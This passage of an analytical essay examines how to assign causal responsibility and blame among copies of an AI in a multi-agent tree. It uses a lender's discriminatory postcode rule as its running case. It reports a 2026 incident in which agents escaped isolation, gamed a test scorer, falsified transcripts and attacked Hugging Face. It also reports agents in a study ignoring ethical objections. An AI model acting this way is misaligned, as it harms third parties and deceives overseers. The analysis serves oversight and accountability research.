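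Early errors are harder to find than late ones. In runs of Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues' automated investigator found 8% of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of the run and 52% of those in the last third. A bad plan may look reasonable until a later step that depends on it fails. In the lender's tree, a method with this weakness would tend to overlook P and pick copies nearer the final answer.

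### What the methods take for granted

Whether an error is decisive depends on what would have happened after a correction, but researchers seldom run the corrected version to the end. Who&When relies on experts' judgement for its labels, and EMFA uses a language model to reason about a hypothetical repair. Chen and colleagues reran systems from a suspicious step with a changed input, which raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. They watched only the next three steps because many failures came from flaws in the system's design that one correction might not overcome.

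The methods also depend on recognising that the run failed. Zheng and colleagues define failure as an incorrect final answer, which suits benchmark questions with a known solution. The lender asked for a rule that would raise profit by 10%, and the rule may do that. EMFA derives its definition of success solely from the original question, which did not mention the law, so it could classify the lender's run as a success, leaving no failure to explain. Before using such a method, the investigator would have to add lawfulness to the definition of success, and nobody in the tree had worked to that definition.

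Each run in these benchmarks is labelled with one culprit and one step. Such labels make scoring easy but fit the lender's case poorly, because its rule got through only after P listed postcode, S used it and five checkers approved it. A method that must return one name will blame a single copy even if the failure needed several.

Wang and colleagues also assume that exactly one agent acts at a time. In a tree, many copies can work in parallel, and which of two errors came first may depend only on which computer was faster. The investigator should therefore order the steps by which answers fed into which questions. Most copies in a tree answer only once, so finding the right copy usually means finding the right step. The lower, step-level scores are therefore probably the better guide to how well these methods would work on a tree.

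### The Hugging Face inquiry

A real incident in July 2026 involved far more agents than any of these benchmarks. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test and had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files. Many were trying to cheat the test's automatic scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

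METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish what each agent had done. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

The investigators could trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it by matching the message to the action that produced it. They checked this on a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant ones. They were initially unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent. Usually it did, but one agent admitted to accidentally posting as another. Some agents then began signing messages cryptographically,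 though at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

The investigators could also trace some of the influence between agents. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work that originated with that coordinator, directly or through other agents.

Influence was harder to establish when agents had the same idea independently. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox on the board. About five hours later another did the same, apparently without having seen the first. The investigators could tell that a later agent had copied the idea because its transcript showed it inspecting an existing mailbox and adopting the convention. From the messages alone, the idea would have appeared to pass from each agent to the next. This problem is likely to be common among copies because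 they share a disposition.

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI research model, each with its own task and history. About 5% ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR could not rule out a few others. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack, but at least one recognised it as malicious and decided to stay out.

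Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some agents had communicated outside the transcripts. About 7% of transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified while experimenting with ways to fool the scorer. METR found only small, obvious falsifications, but it could have missed subtler ones.

Three people could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. The findings about individual motives are therefore less certain than those about who wrote which message.

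No one could rerun the main model to see what would have happened if a particular agent had acted differently. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident, and neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers had access to it.

Neither attribution rule identifies a satisfying culprit here. The agent that started the main message board is a doubtful choice for the earliest decisive error, because other agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier and the group would quite possibly have formed without that agent. The missed-check rule applies only if an agent had the job of stopping the others, and METR describes none. Its search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried to.

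Because so many agents were running on one model, the cause may lie in whatever made that model inclined to join in. According to The Decoder, METR wants full investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, which could take weeks or months. In this case, one researcher pointed out that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain situations. The inquiry's scope did not include whether that training explains why they followed one another's requests.

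## Dividing causal responsibility among the copies

The obvious way to tell which copies in the lender's tree mattered is to ask, for each, whether the exclusion would have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. P and S both pass, for the same reason their errors were decisive. R also passes, because it could have asked for a lawful rule at the start.

No checker passes the test, because the rule would still have gone out if any one of them had voted no. So none of the five votes counts as a cause, even though the rule needed at least three of them to go out. Adding more careless checkers would make each one look even less responsible. The decisive-error rule fails in the same way, because it also considers correcting only one step at a time.

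There are several ways to repair the test. The calculations below assume that the exclusion needs R, P, S and at least three yes votes, and that each contribution could have been present or absent regardless of the others. The second assumption simplifies the tree, in which S's choice depends on P's list and the checkers vote on whatever S picks.

### Sets of conditions that were enough

The NESS test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. To apply it, an investigator looks for a group of things that actually happened and were together enough to produce the harm, then checks whether the group would still have been enough without the contribution in question.

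Braham and van Hees (2009), in *Degrees of Causation*, describe three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Two people can lift the trunk, but all three do. Since the rescue would still have succeeded if any one of them had not helped, the but-for test implies that nobody's lifting caused it. On the NESS test each walker is a cause, because any two of them are enough to lift the trunk and none could lift it alone.

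The investigator can show that C1's vote was a cause by taking the set containing R, P, S and the yes votes of C1, C2 and C3. This set was enough to produce the exclusion, but without C1's vote it has only two yes votes, which are not enough. The same reasoning shows that the votes of the other four checkers were causes. It does not show that a ninth copy that only formatted the rule as a table was a cause, because any set that is enough with the table is also enough without it.

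The test must be applied only to what the copies actually did. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, imagine an assassin who poisons a victim and a second assassin who plans to shoot only if the first has not used the poison. If that plan counts as an act, the test makes the second assassin a cause of the death, even though he never fired. Similarly, any copy that received P's question would have listed postcode, but only P received it, so the others contributed nothing.

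A more serious difficulty is that the test doesn't define "enough". In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots Pamela dead before the poison works. Poisoned tea seems to be enough for a death, so the test may count Claire as a cause. A similar problem would arise if a second copy sent S the same list as P after S had already picked the rule. Halpern proposes writing down a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and gives an equation for how each depends on the others. A model of the lender's tree could include a variable for whether S read each list, which would keep the late list from counting as a cause. People may still disagree about which model is right, but Halpern thinks that is what they should be debating.

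### How many votes would have had to change

NESS counts both R and C1 as causes, although R could have stopped the exclusion by itself and C1 could not. Chockler and Halpern measure this difference in *Responsibility and Blame*. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that cause makes the difference by itself. Anything that was not a cause has a degree of 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before the result is 6–5 and one more switch would reverse it, so each voter for the winner has a degree of 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each voter for the winner has a degree of 1.

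R, P and S need no other changes to be decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. For C1, two other checkers would have to vote no before its vote was decisive, so its degree is 1/(2+1) = 1/3. If one checker had voted no, each of the four yes voters would have a degree of 1/2. If two had voted no, each of the three yes voters would have a degree of 1.

C1's degree therefore triples if two colleagues vote no, even though C1 behaves as before. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions out of the measure, so it doesn't show how much criticism C1 deserves, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The measure is most useful for deciding where to make a repair. Changing R, P or S alone would have prevented the exclusion, but changing C1 alone would not. Chockler and Halpern also use the measure to study fault tolerance, since a system fails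 if a component with a degree of 1 fails.

The exact formula is easier to dispute than the idea behind it. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and notes that 1/2ᵏ, which would give each checker 1/4, sometimes matches people's intuitions better. He also cites experiments in which people seem to assign responsibility in roughly this way, though later work suggests that they consider how many different sets of changes would make a contribution decisive, as well as the size of the smallest set.

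The degrees add up to 4⅔ at 5–0 and to 6 at 3–2, so they are not shares of a single harm. Dividing one harm among eight copies requires a measure whose parts add up to one.

### Dividing one harm into shares

The Shapley value, from game theory, has this property. It is calculated from all 40,320 orders in which the eight contributions could arrive one at a time. In each order, the contribution whose arrival first makes those present enough for the exclusion gets full credit. Each contribution's share is the proportion of orders in which it gets the credit.

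C1 gets the credit only if R, P, S and exactly two other checkers arrive before it. It must therefore arrive sixth, which has a probability of 1/8, and the last two contributions must both be checkers. Of the 21 possible pairs among the other seven contributions, 6 consist of two checkers, so C1's share is 1/8 × 6/21 = 1/28, or about 0.04. The five checkers together get 5/28. R, P and S are in identical positions, so they split the remaining 23/28 equally and each gets 23/84, or about 0.27.

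If the vote had been 3–2, all six contributions to the exclusion would have been necessary, and each would have a share of 1/6. Chockler and Halpern had this kind of case in mind when they suggested using the Shapley value. Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has a degree of responsibility of 1, and so does each of the 100 winning voters in a 100–99 election, even though they produced the result together. The Shapley value gives the sole voter a share of 1 and each of the 100 voters a share of 1/100.

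Developers have a similar reason to use the Shapley value. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method that reruns a failed AI agent from a chosen step to see whether the failure recurs. If the failure needed two bad steps, each looks fully responsible when it is redrawn and the other is kept, so their effects add up to about 2. Each looks irrelevant when the other has already been redrawn. The Shapley value averages over these cases and gives each step half the responsibility.

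Braham and van Hees prefer to count the sets that the NESS test picks out. In the lender's tree there are 16 sufficient sets, because R, P and S can combine with any three, four or five yes votes. R, P and S are necessary in all 16. Each checker is necessary only in the 6 sets that have exactly three yes votes including its own. The counts for R, P, S and the five checkers add up to 78, so R, P and S each have a share of 16/78 and each checker has 6/78.

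| Measure | R, P or S, vote 5–0 | Each checker, vote 5–0 | Each yes voter, vote 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| NESS test | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Braham and van Hees's share | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

A checker's share is about twice as large on Braham and van Hees's measure as on Shapley's, and no fact about the tree determines which measure is right. The Shapley value follows from a set of axioms, one of which specifies how the shares in two separate games must combine when the games are joined. Braham and van Hees see no reason why causal shares should obey that axiom, since joining two situations creates a new causal structure. Both measures rank R, P and S above the checkers, and that ranking is safer to rely on than the exact shares.

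Causal shares are useful for dividing a fixed total, such as a compensation bill, but they don't show that anyone should pay in proportion. Braham and van Hees describe a junior officer who orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, who could have countermanded the order, stays silent. Their causal shares are equal, but the senior officer's authority makes him more responsible. Chockler and Halpern note that American tort law may also let a victim recover the full amount from one of several wrongdoers.

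The calculation becomes difficult in a large tree because eight contributions have 256 possible subsets and thirty have over a billion. According to *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), published experiments with Shapley methods that evaluate many subsets had gone no higher than about a thousand agents. *Causal Agent Replay* samples random orders to keep the calculation manageable.

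*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises a different objection, that these methods score hypothetical modified runs instead of the run that took place. This matters less if the investigator wants to know what to repair, since a repair is itself a modification, but more if they want to establish what P contributed to the actual run, because the record does not show which rule S would have picked from a different list.

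### What a checker had reason to expect

None of these measures takes account of what a copy believed. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a degree of blame, which is the agent's expected degree of responsibility, given the situations it considered possible before acting and how likely it thought each one was. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The one with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but if each thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

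Suppose C1 thought there was a 2% chance that the rule was discriminatory and expected the other four checkers to vote yes. In the 2% of cases where the rule excludes the minority, C1's degree of responsibility is 1/3. In the other 98%, there is no exclusion, so its degree of responsibility is 0. C1's degree of blame is therefore 0.02 × 1/3, or about 0.007. If all five checkers thought the same way, their degrees of blame add up to about 0.03.

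This is a numerical example of the problem of many hands. The exclusion happened, and it needed at least three of these votes, but each checker's blame is close to zero and so is the total. This is because each checker thought the harm unlikely and expected to be one of five yes voters when three would be enough. Even a checker that was certain the rule was discriminatory would have a degree of blame of only 1/3 if it expected the others to approve the rule anyway.

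Each degree of blame depends on one agent's beliefs, and different agents' beliefs need not be consistent with each other. The total of 0.03 therefore doesn't mean that the checkers are to blame for 3% of the exclusion and somebody else for the other 97%. The ten marksmen's degrees of blame add up to 10 if each is sure that he has the live bullet, and to 0 if each is sure that he has a blank, although one bullet killed the prisoner in either case.

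The checkers' individual degrees of blame add up to more than their blame as a group. Treated as a single agent that could have voted no, the five would have a degree of responsibility of 1 if the rule was discriminatory, so their degree of blame as a group would be 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) considers fishermen who could have saved their fishery by acting together. It gives the collective a degree of blameworthiness close to 1 and leaves open how to divide this among the individuals. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) proposes starting with the group's blame and dividing it by the Shapley value. Five checkers in identical positions would then each have a degree of blame of 0.02 / 5 = 0.004.

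The result also depends on whose estimate is used. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure. His degree of blame is 0 given his actual beliefs, but high given the beliefs he would have had if he had read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. If a careful checker would have put the chance of discrimination at 40%, C1's degree of blame by that standard would be about 0.13. The formula cannot be used to decide whether C1 deserves the low figure, because that is a question about fault.

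### Copies that make the same mistake

Everything so far has assumed that one checker could vote differently while the others stayed the same, which is doubtful for copies that share a disposition.

If each checker is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among five cuts the rate of missed bad rules from 20% to about 6%, but only if their errors are independent. If the five always agree, they miss 20% of bad rules, the same as one checker, although a unanimous vote may sound more reassuring than a single checker's report.

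Most real groups will fall somewhere between these extremes. If the checkers all give the same answer on half of all occasions and err independently on the other half, they miss a bad rule about 13% of the time. Adding more checkers removes nearly all the misses on the independent occasions but none on the others, so the rate never falls below 10%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a more general version of this result. If some situations make each member of a committee more likely to be wrong than right, a larger committee will still get those situations wrong.

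The loss is commonly expressed as an effective number of votes, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts at a problem, correlated at 0.3, which are worth about 2.6 independent attempts.

Measured correlations are often higher than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language-model judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

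Repeated runs of one model can make even more similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models made rough numerical estimates, the correlation between errors was 0.906 for two runs of the same model and 0.591 for different models. Thirty runs of one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent runs. At a correlation of 0.906, the lender's five checkers would be equivalent to about 1.08 independent ones, though a vote on a lending rule is a different task and larger models may behave differently.

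Shared errors also change what a voting rule can achieve. Suppose one no vote could block the lender's rule, and each of five checkers misses a bad rule 20% of the time. If the checkers were independent, they would let a bad rule through only about 0.03% of the time, but if they always agreed, they would let it through 20% of the time. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and concludes that the best threshold can depend on how errors are correlated.

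### Changing the disposition instead of a vote

If the checkers cannot differ, it makes no sense to ask what would have happened had C1 voted no while the other four voted yes, because that case is impossible. C1's degree of responsibility of 1/3 also relied on an impossible case, in which two checkers vote no and three vote yes.

Chockler and Halpern allow an investigator to rule out unreasonable hypothetical cases. If the investigator rules out every split vote, none of the five votes is a cause of the exclusion on its own. Showing that C1's vote was decisive requires comparing its yes with its no while holding the other votes fixed, and at least one side of that comparison is a split vote.

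The better response is to stop treating the five votes as five variables. Halpern describes an election in which one voter controls a block of eight votes and another controls a block of three, and both choose the winner. If neither can split a block, only the first voter is a cause of the victory, with a degree of 1. If they can split their blocks, the second is a cause too, with a degree of 1/2. The right model depends on the options people actually had. In another of his examples, the variable for a factory's discharge into a river should have two values if the factory can only switch the discharge on or off, but many if it can adjust the flow.

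If the five checkers cannot differ, their votes can only change together. The variable that can change is their shared disposition, meaning how a copy of this kind responds to the question the checkers received. Changing that response from yes to no changes all five votes and removes the exclusion. No other change is necessary, so the disposition's degree of responsibility is 1.

Counting the checkers' response as one contribution alongside R, P and S also changes the shares. All four contributions are then necessary, so each has a Shapley share of 1/4. When the checkers counted as five, their combined share was 5/28, or about 0.18. Their degree of blame becomes 0.02, the same as the single agent's, and the figure of 0.007 for each checker no longer describes a choice that anyone had.

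R, P and S share the disposition too, so a change in it could prevent the exclusion earlier. A habit of asking whom a rule would shut out might have led R to mention the law or S to ask for a map. But "the disposition was responsible" is too vague to help an investigator much, because some change in disposition would prevent almost any harm. For example, a model that refused every question would never exclude anybody. The investigator should name a specific change, make it in every copy, and rerun the tree to see whether the exclusion disappears and the lender still gets a workable rule.

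A critic could object that this ignores real differences between the copies. P saw which facts predict repayment, S saw a list, and the checkers saw a finished rule. If C3 had also received a map of where the minority lives, it would be absurd to describe its yes vote in the same terms as C1's just because both came from the same model.

But the shared disposition is a way of responding to inputs, and each copy can receive different inputs. If f stands for the disposition and xᵢ for what copy i was shown, the copy's answer is f(xᵢ). An investigator can change f, which affects every copy, or change one xᵢ, which affects copy i directly and the others only through the answers it passes on. If C3 had the map and still voted yes, the fault is in f, because it failed to use the map, but if C1 voted yes without a map, f may be fine and the problem may lie in x₁.

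The same measures apply to the inputs. Suppose none of the checkers had the map, and any checker that received it would vote no. Giving it to C1 alone would leave a majority of four to one, so its absence from C1's question has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. If R wrote one question and sent it to all five, leaving the map out of that question has a degree of 1. The copies still differ, but the difference results from the choices of whoever decided what each of them would see.

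However, different instructions do not guarantee different mistakes. *Model Capability Dominates* reports an attempt to make voters' errors less correlated by giving each voter a different strategy for solving competition mathematics problems, and calls the idea intuitive but wrong. Unlike a new strategy, a map adds facts, so this result doesn't show that the map would have been useless to C1. To find out, the investigator would have to give C1 the map and rerun the vote.

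Copies with identical inputs can also answer differently by chance, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, runs shared an average error on each question, and the differences that remained after subtracting it were almost uncorrelated between runs. If C1 votes no in 20 out of 100 reruns, it could realistically have cast a lone no vote, and its individual degree of 1/3 is still meaningful. If it votes yes in all 100, the investigator has little reason to single out C1's vote and should look at the disposition and the question.

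## Judging whether any copy was at fault

A copy can have a large share in causing the exclusion without doing anything wrong. P's share is as large as S's on every measure, yet P only answered its question correctly. Blame also requires agency, control, relevant knowledge and wrongdoing. We can start with copies of a person, because nobody doubts that they are agents.

### Eight runs of Hugh

Suppose every copy in the lender's tree is Hugh. Nobody threatened him in any of his eight seats, and in nearly all of them he could have given a different answer. C1, for example, could have voted no, though the rule would still have passed. The exception is R at the end of the run, when the majority vote bound it to send the rule.

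| Copy | What it had in front of it | What it could have done instead |
|---|---|---|
| R | The lender's request, the other copies' answers and the finished rule | Mention the law in its questions |
| P | A question about which facts predict repayment | Leave out postcode, or attach a warning |
| S | P's list and a request for the most profitable rule | Ask whether any of the facts were off limits |
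| C1 to C5 | The rule and a question about technical soundness | Vote no, or ask what "sound" covers |

The record does not show what Hugh already knew. No copy had a map of where the minority lives, but Hugh may well know that some groups live mostly in certain districts and that a lender can shut them out by postcode. If he does, all eight copies know it. Each copy still needed to connect that knowledge with the case in front of it, which was much easier for some copies than for others.

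R had the best chance to prevent the malign answer. It read the lender's request, so it knew the answer would decide who got a loan, and it wrote the question that asked S for the most profitable rule without mentioning the law. If a careful person in R's place would have mentioned the law, R was at fault. But that fault would be carelessness, which is much less serious than wanting to exclude anyone, and R could reply that it had five checkers to catch such mistakes.

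The case against the others is weaker. P and S answered their questions correctly, so they did wrong only if they should have looked beyond those questions. The checkers did wrong if their job included checking the law and they could tell that it did. Their blame stays low only if they had no reason to be more suspicious.

### Runs of a model

If the copies are runs of an AI model, it is uncertain whether any of them can deserve blame. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes two broad positions. On accommodating views, an AI system could in principle have the capacities that moral agency requires, such as rationality and normative judgement, if its functional organisation were complex enough. On sceptical views, current systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or intentionality (having thoughts that are about something), or they behave as reasons recommend but not because of those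 reasons.

The case for blame rests on what a model can do. If S can recognise an unlawful rule when it has the facts, explain what is wrong with it and pick another, S does much of what people expect of a responsible adult. But this evidence comes entirely from its answers, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that good answers in morally difficult cases do not show the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) goes further, arguing that models built on the transformer, as most language models are, fail the necessary conditions of responsibility. On its account, a responsible agent must be able to bear commitments, which requires authorship of its acts and free will.

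Whichever side is right about models in general, a single run is a poor candidate for blame. S begins with its question and ends with its answer, so it can't stand by the rule next week or apologise to the rejected applicants. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law should sanction AI agents directly because a competent agent, conscious or not, will avoid behaviour if the penalty gets in the way of its goals. However, the penalty has to fall on the agent that misbehaved, and it is unclear whether identical copies are one agent or many. S owns nothing and no longer exists, so it can't be penalised, and a penalty on the model would fall on C1 as much as on S.

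Even if no run can be blameworthy, a run can still have a functional fault, as a brake can. A run has such a fault if it gives an answer that a properly working copy would not have given with the same question and information. Someone can correct the fault without deciding whether the run deserved anything.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, attributes most foreseeable unsafe behaviour to models having harmful values, limited knowledge of themselves, the world or the context, or too little wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. If S drops the rule once it has the map and the law, it lacked knowledge, and the question it was given needs correcting. If it keeps the rule, the model's training needs correcting. A fault in training is more worrying because every other copy has it too, and Anthropic wants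 people to be able to find and correct such flaws before they spread.

An investigator can therefore look for faults without first settling whether models are moral agents. Excuses still matter, because a run that lacked the information it needed is not faulty, just as a brake is not faulty if nobody pressed it.

### Ignorance by design

The copies in the lender's tree lacked that information because such trees are designed to withhold it. A narrow question makes a copy harder to manipulate and its answer easier to check. Anyone with P's list and the repayment data can test whether some other rule would have earned more than S's.

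But an inspector who checked the lender's tree this way would pass every answer. P's facts predict repayment, S's rule is the most profitable, and the rule runs correctly on the data. An inspector would find the exclusion only by considering the answers' combined effect.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, raised a deeper worry in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). A translator has knowledge that he cannot put into words and can use only when he reads a whole sentence. Dai suspected that people know how to be helpful in much the same way. They picture the person asking, notice what is ambiguous in the request and weigh it against what that person cares about. An overseer who sees only fragments cannot use much of this knowledge, so he will take requests too literally, often without noticing another meaning.

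Christiano had already accepted that his proposal replaces the human with an "impoverished overseer" who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He and Dai disagreed about how much this matters. Dai imagined asking an AI to make him money and having it secretly hack into his bank because it did not know that this was against his morals. Christiano called this a failure of competence that a capable system could probably avoid. In his view, it would be a failure of corrigibility only if the AI hid the hacking because it knew that Dai would otherwise correct it.

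Christiano's distinction concerns what the AI was trying to do, so it does not settle whether the AI was at fault. An agent can be aligned in Christiano's sense and still be negligent. A human assistant who broke into a bank for his employer could hardly excuse himself by saying that he meant well and had not realised anyone would mind.

In the same exchange, Christiano wrote that "A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned". He hoped to show that each round of amplification preserves alignment, but said the argument was not trivial. Part of his answer was to word the questions better. A copy should never ask only for the fastest way to make the user toast. It might also ask for the pros and cons, so that whoever devises the method considers its drawbacks at the same time. By this standard, the lender's tree went wrong when R asked only for the most profitable rule.

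Another participant suggested that AI researchers could train the overseers in advance to spot ambiguities. Dai objected that people who followed such training while working on tiny inputs would be "human transistors", carrying out an algorithm that somebody else wrote. If Dai is right, any fault would be in the instructions, and it makes little sense to blame even a copy of Hugh in that role, because he would no longer be exercising much judgement of his own.

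The exchange did not settle the matter. Dai acknowledged misunderstanding what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and Christiano called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work. Christiano did not expect to find a set of basic reasoning steps already good at detecting ambiguity, but hoped that a tree built from simple steps would become good at it as the tree grew. The lender's tree had only eight copies, and nothing in it was good at detecting ambiguity.

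### When ignorance excuses

People usually accept ignorance as an excuse unless the ignorant person is to blame for it. The philosopher Holly Smith calls the failure that caused the ignorance a "benighting act". In one of her examples, a doctor harms a premature baby with a treatment that he would have known was dangerous if he had kept up with his medical journals.

This idea is hard to apply to a copy because a copy has almost no past of its own. All eight copies share Hugh's past up to the moment the question arrived. If Hugh never bothered to learn that postcodes can reveal ethnicity, that counts against C5 as much as against P. P can be individually to blame only for ignorance it could have removed between reading its question and answering it.

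Some philosophers, including Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman, think someone who acts in ignorance is blameworthy only if the ignorance traces back to something he did while knowing it was wrong. On this view, a copy would be blameworthy only if it noticed a problem and deliberately looked away, or if Hugh had knowingly neglected to learn something earlier. Others think it is enough that the person could reasonably have been expected to know better. This second view seems more suitable here, because under the first, a copy that never thinks about what its answers are for is safer from blame than one that sometimes does.

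What P could reasonably have been expected to notice depends on how the question was worded. From "Which facts about applicants predict repayment?", Hugh can tell that somebody is going to judge people by his list. A careful person might then wonder whether postcode should be on it. "Which of these columns best predicts column nine?" contains no such hint. If P received only that question, its ignorance excuses it completely, even though the list and the harm would be the same.

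The hint matters because it can give a copy a duty to ask what its answer is for. In a pure tree, copies question only the copies below them, so P's answer is its only way to reach R. P could still write "postcode, but find out who lives there before using it", or reply that it cannot answer until it knows the purpose. If the system accepts only a bare list, P has no way to ask, so it can't have a duty to.

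A duty to ask every time would also defeat the purpose of the tree. If a billion copies waited to learn what their answers were for, the tree would never finish. The information would also weaken the tree's security. In the earlier example with 16 subquestions, a copy needed at least 32 equally likely guesses about where its question came from. Suppose S asks only whether its answer will affect how somebody treats people, and this is true of half the 32. A yes leaves 16 possibilities, half the number needed. The duty should therefore apply when the question itself suggests that people could be harmed and nothing in it suggests that anyone has considered this.

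A copy that did not ask may say, "I only answered my subquestion." This is a good defence if the copy could not tell that anything was wrong and could reasonably leave the rest to others. It fails if the copy noticed the problem, or if a careful reader of the same question would have.

Leaving the rest to others is also harder to justify among copies than among colleagues. An employee who overlooks the law can hope that the company's lawyer is more careful than he is. S knows that R and the checkers are also Hugh. S can rely on another copy to see more of the case, but has no reason to think that copy is more conscientious. If Hugh doesn't usually think about the law when someone asks him for a profitable rule, S has no reason to expect that he thought about it when he wrote the question.

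### One agent against a team

The argument so far has assumed that a copy that sees the whole case would behave better than one that sees only a fragment. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, giving the same tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. Most of the authors work at Anthropic, and their main results concern Claude Opus 4.1, an older Anthropic model.

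Each of the 12 tasks set a business goal against an ethical one. In ten, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. Each was based on conduct that a US federal agency had taken action against, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. The team's members had roles such as research director or web-search intern and emailed one another. A communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing, which makes the comparison fairer.

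Language models from several companies graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on business value and on what the paper calls ethics. The business criteria were how well a proposal addressed the client's problem, how original and actionable it was, how much it would save, how quickly it would work and how much value it would create. The eight ethics criteria, on matters such as discrimination, cruelty and privacy, were adapted from a constitution Anthropic had published for Claude. The ethics score therefore measures how well a proposal follows the developer's own specification, which may not be the same as how ethical it is.

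The other two tasks involved writing software, so Shen and colleagues could run the programs and measure the results. A news recommender had to attract views without promoting misinformation, and a hospital program had to keep treatment costs down without missing cases of sepsis. They then converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

On average, the teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics. In one task that closely resembled the lender's case, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentioned that its most profitable customers often included poorer households and certain minority communities. In a blog summary of the paper, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on this task, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

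In the sample answers, the single agent refused to help the bank exploit these customers and proposed fairer loans and financial education instead. The team proposed finding postcodes where households earned less than $45,000 and offering residents loans designed to keep them refinancing. The team's summary of the bank's request dropped the mention of minorities but kept the bank's wish for a strategy it could defend to regulators.

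Refusals explain only part of the single agents' lead in ethics scores. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a very high ethics score. Across the consultancy tasks, their lead was 2.92 points on the original scale, and it fell to 2.27 when the researchers removed all refusals.

The graders might also have rewarded cautious wording. To check, the researchers asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what each would do if carried out, without telling them which came from teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, these raters gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. The language models had given the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85. The human ratings therefore confirmed the direction of the difference and roughly its size. However, the raters were crowdworkers without special training in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal, so we can't tell how far raters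 would have agreed.

### Dropped constraints and ignored objections

The transcripts suggest two reasons for the teams' lower scores. One is that constraints disappeared when the teams divided the work. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, just did them. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation saying that the system would minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent.

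The other reason is that objections had no effect. In the consultancy, some agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had sent them. Others kept the harmful suggestion and added a caveat. In the software team, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy without pointing out the conflict.

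These two failures deserve different judgements. An agent that calculated revenue without hearing of any concern has much the same excuse as S. An agent that read an objection and left the objector out of later emails lacks that excuse, because it had the relevant information and could have acted on it. If any agent in these teams was at fault, it was this kind. Shen and colleagues suggest that each agent may have assumed that ethics was somebody else's job. That fits the transcripts, but the researchers did not test it separately.

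The same model usually considered ethics when it worked as a single agent on the whole task, so it was not simply indifferent. This suggests that the fault lay in how the teams divided and passed on the work. This evidence is weaker than what the earlier test of giving a checker the map would provide, because a team member also had a different role from the single agent and received emails from other agents.

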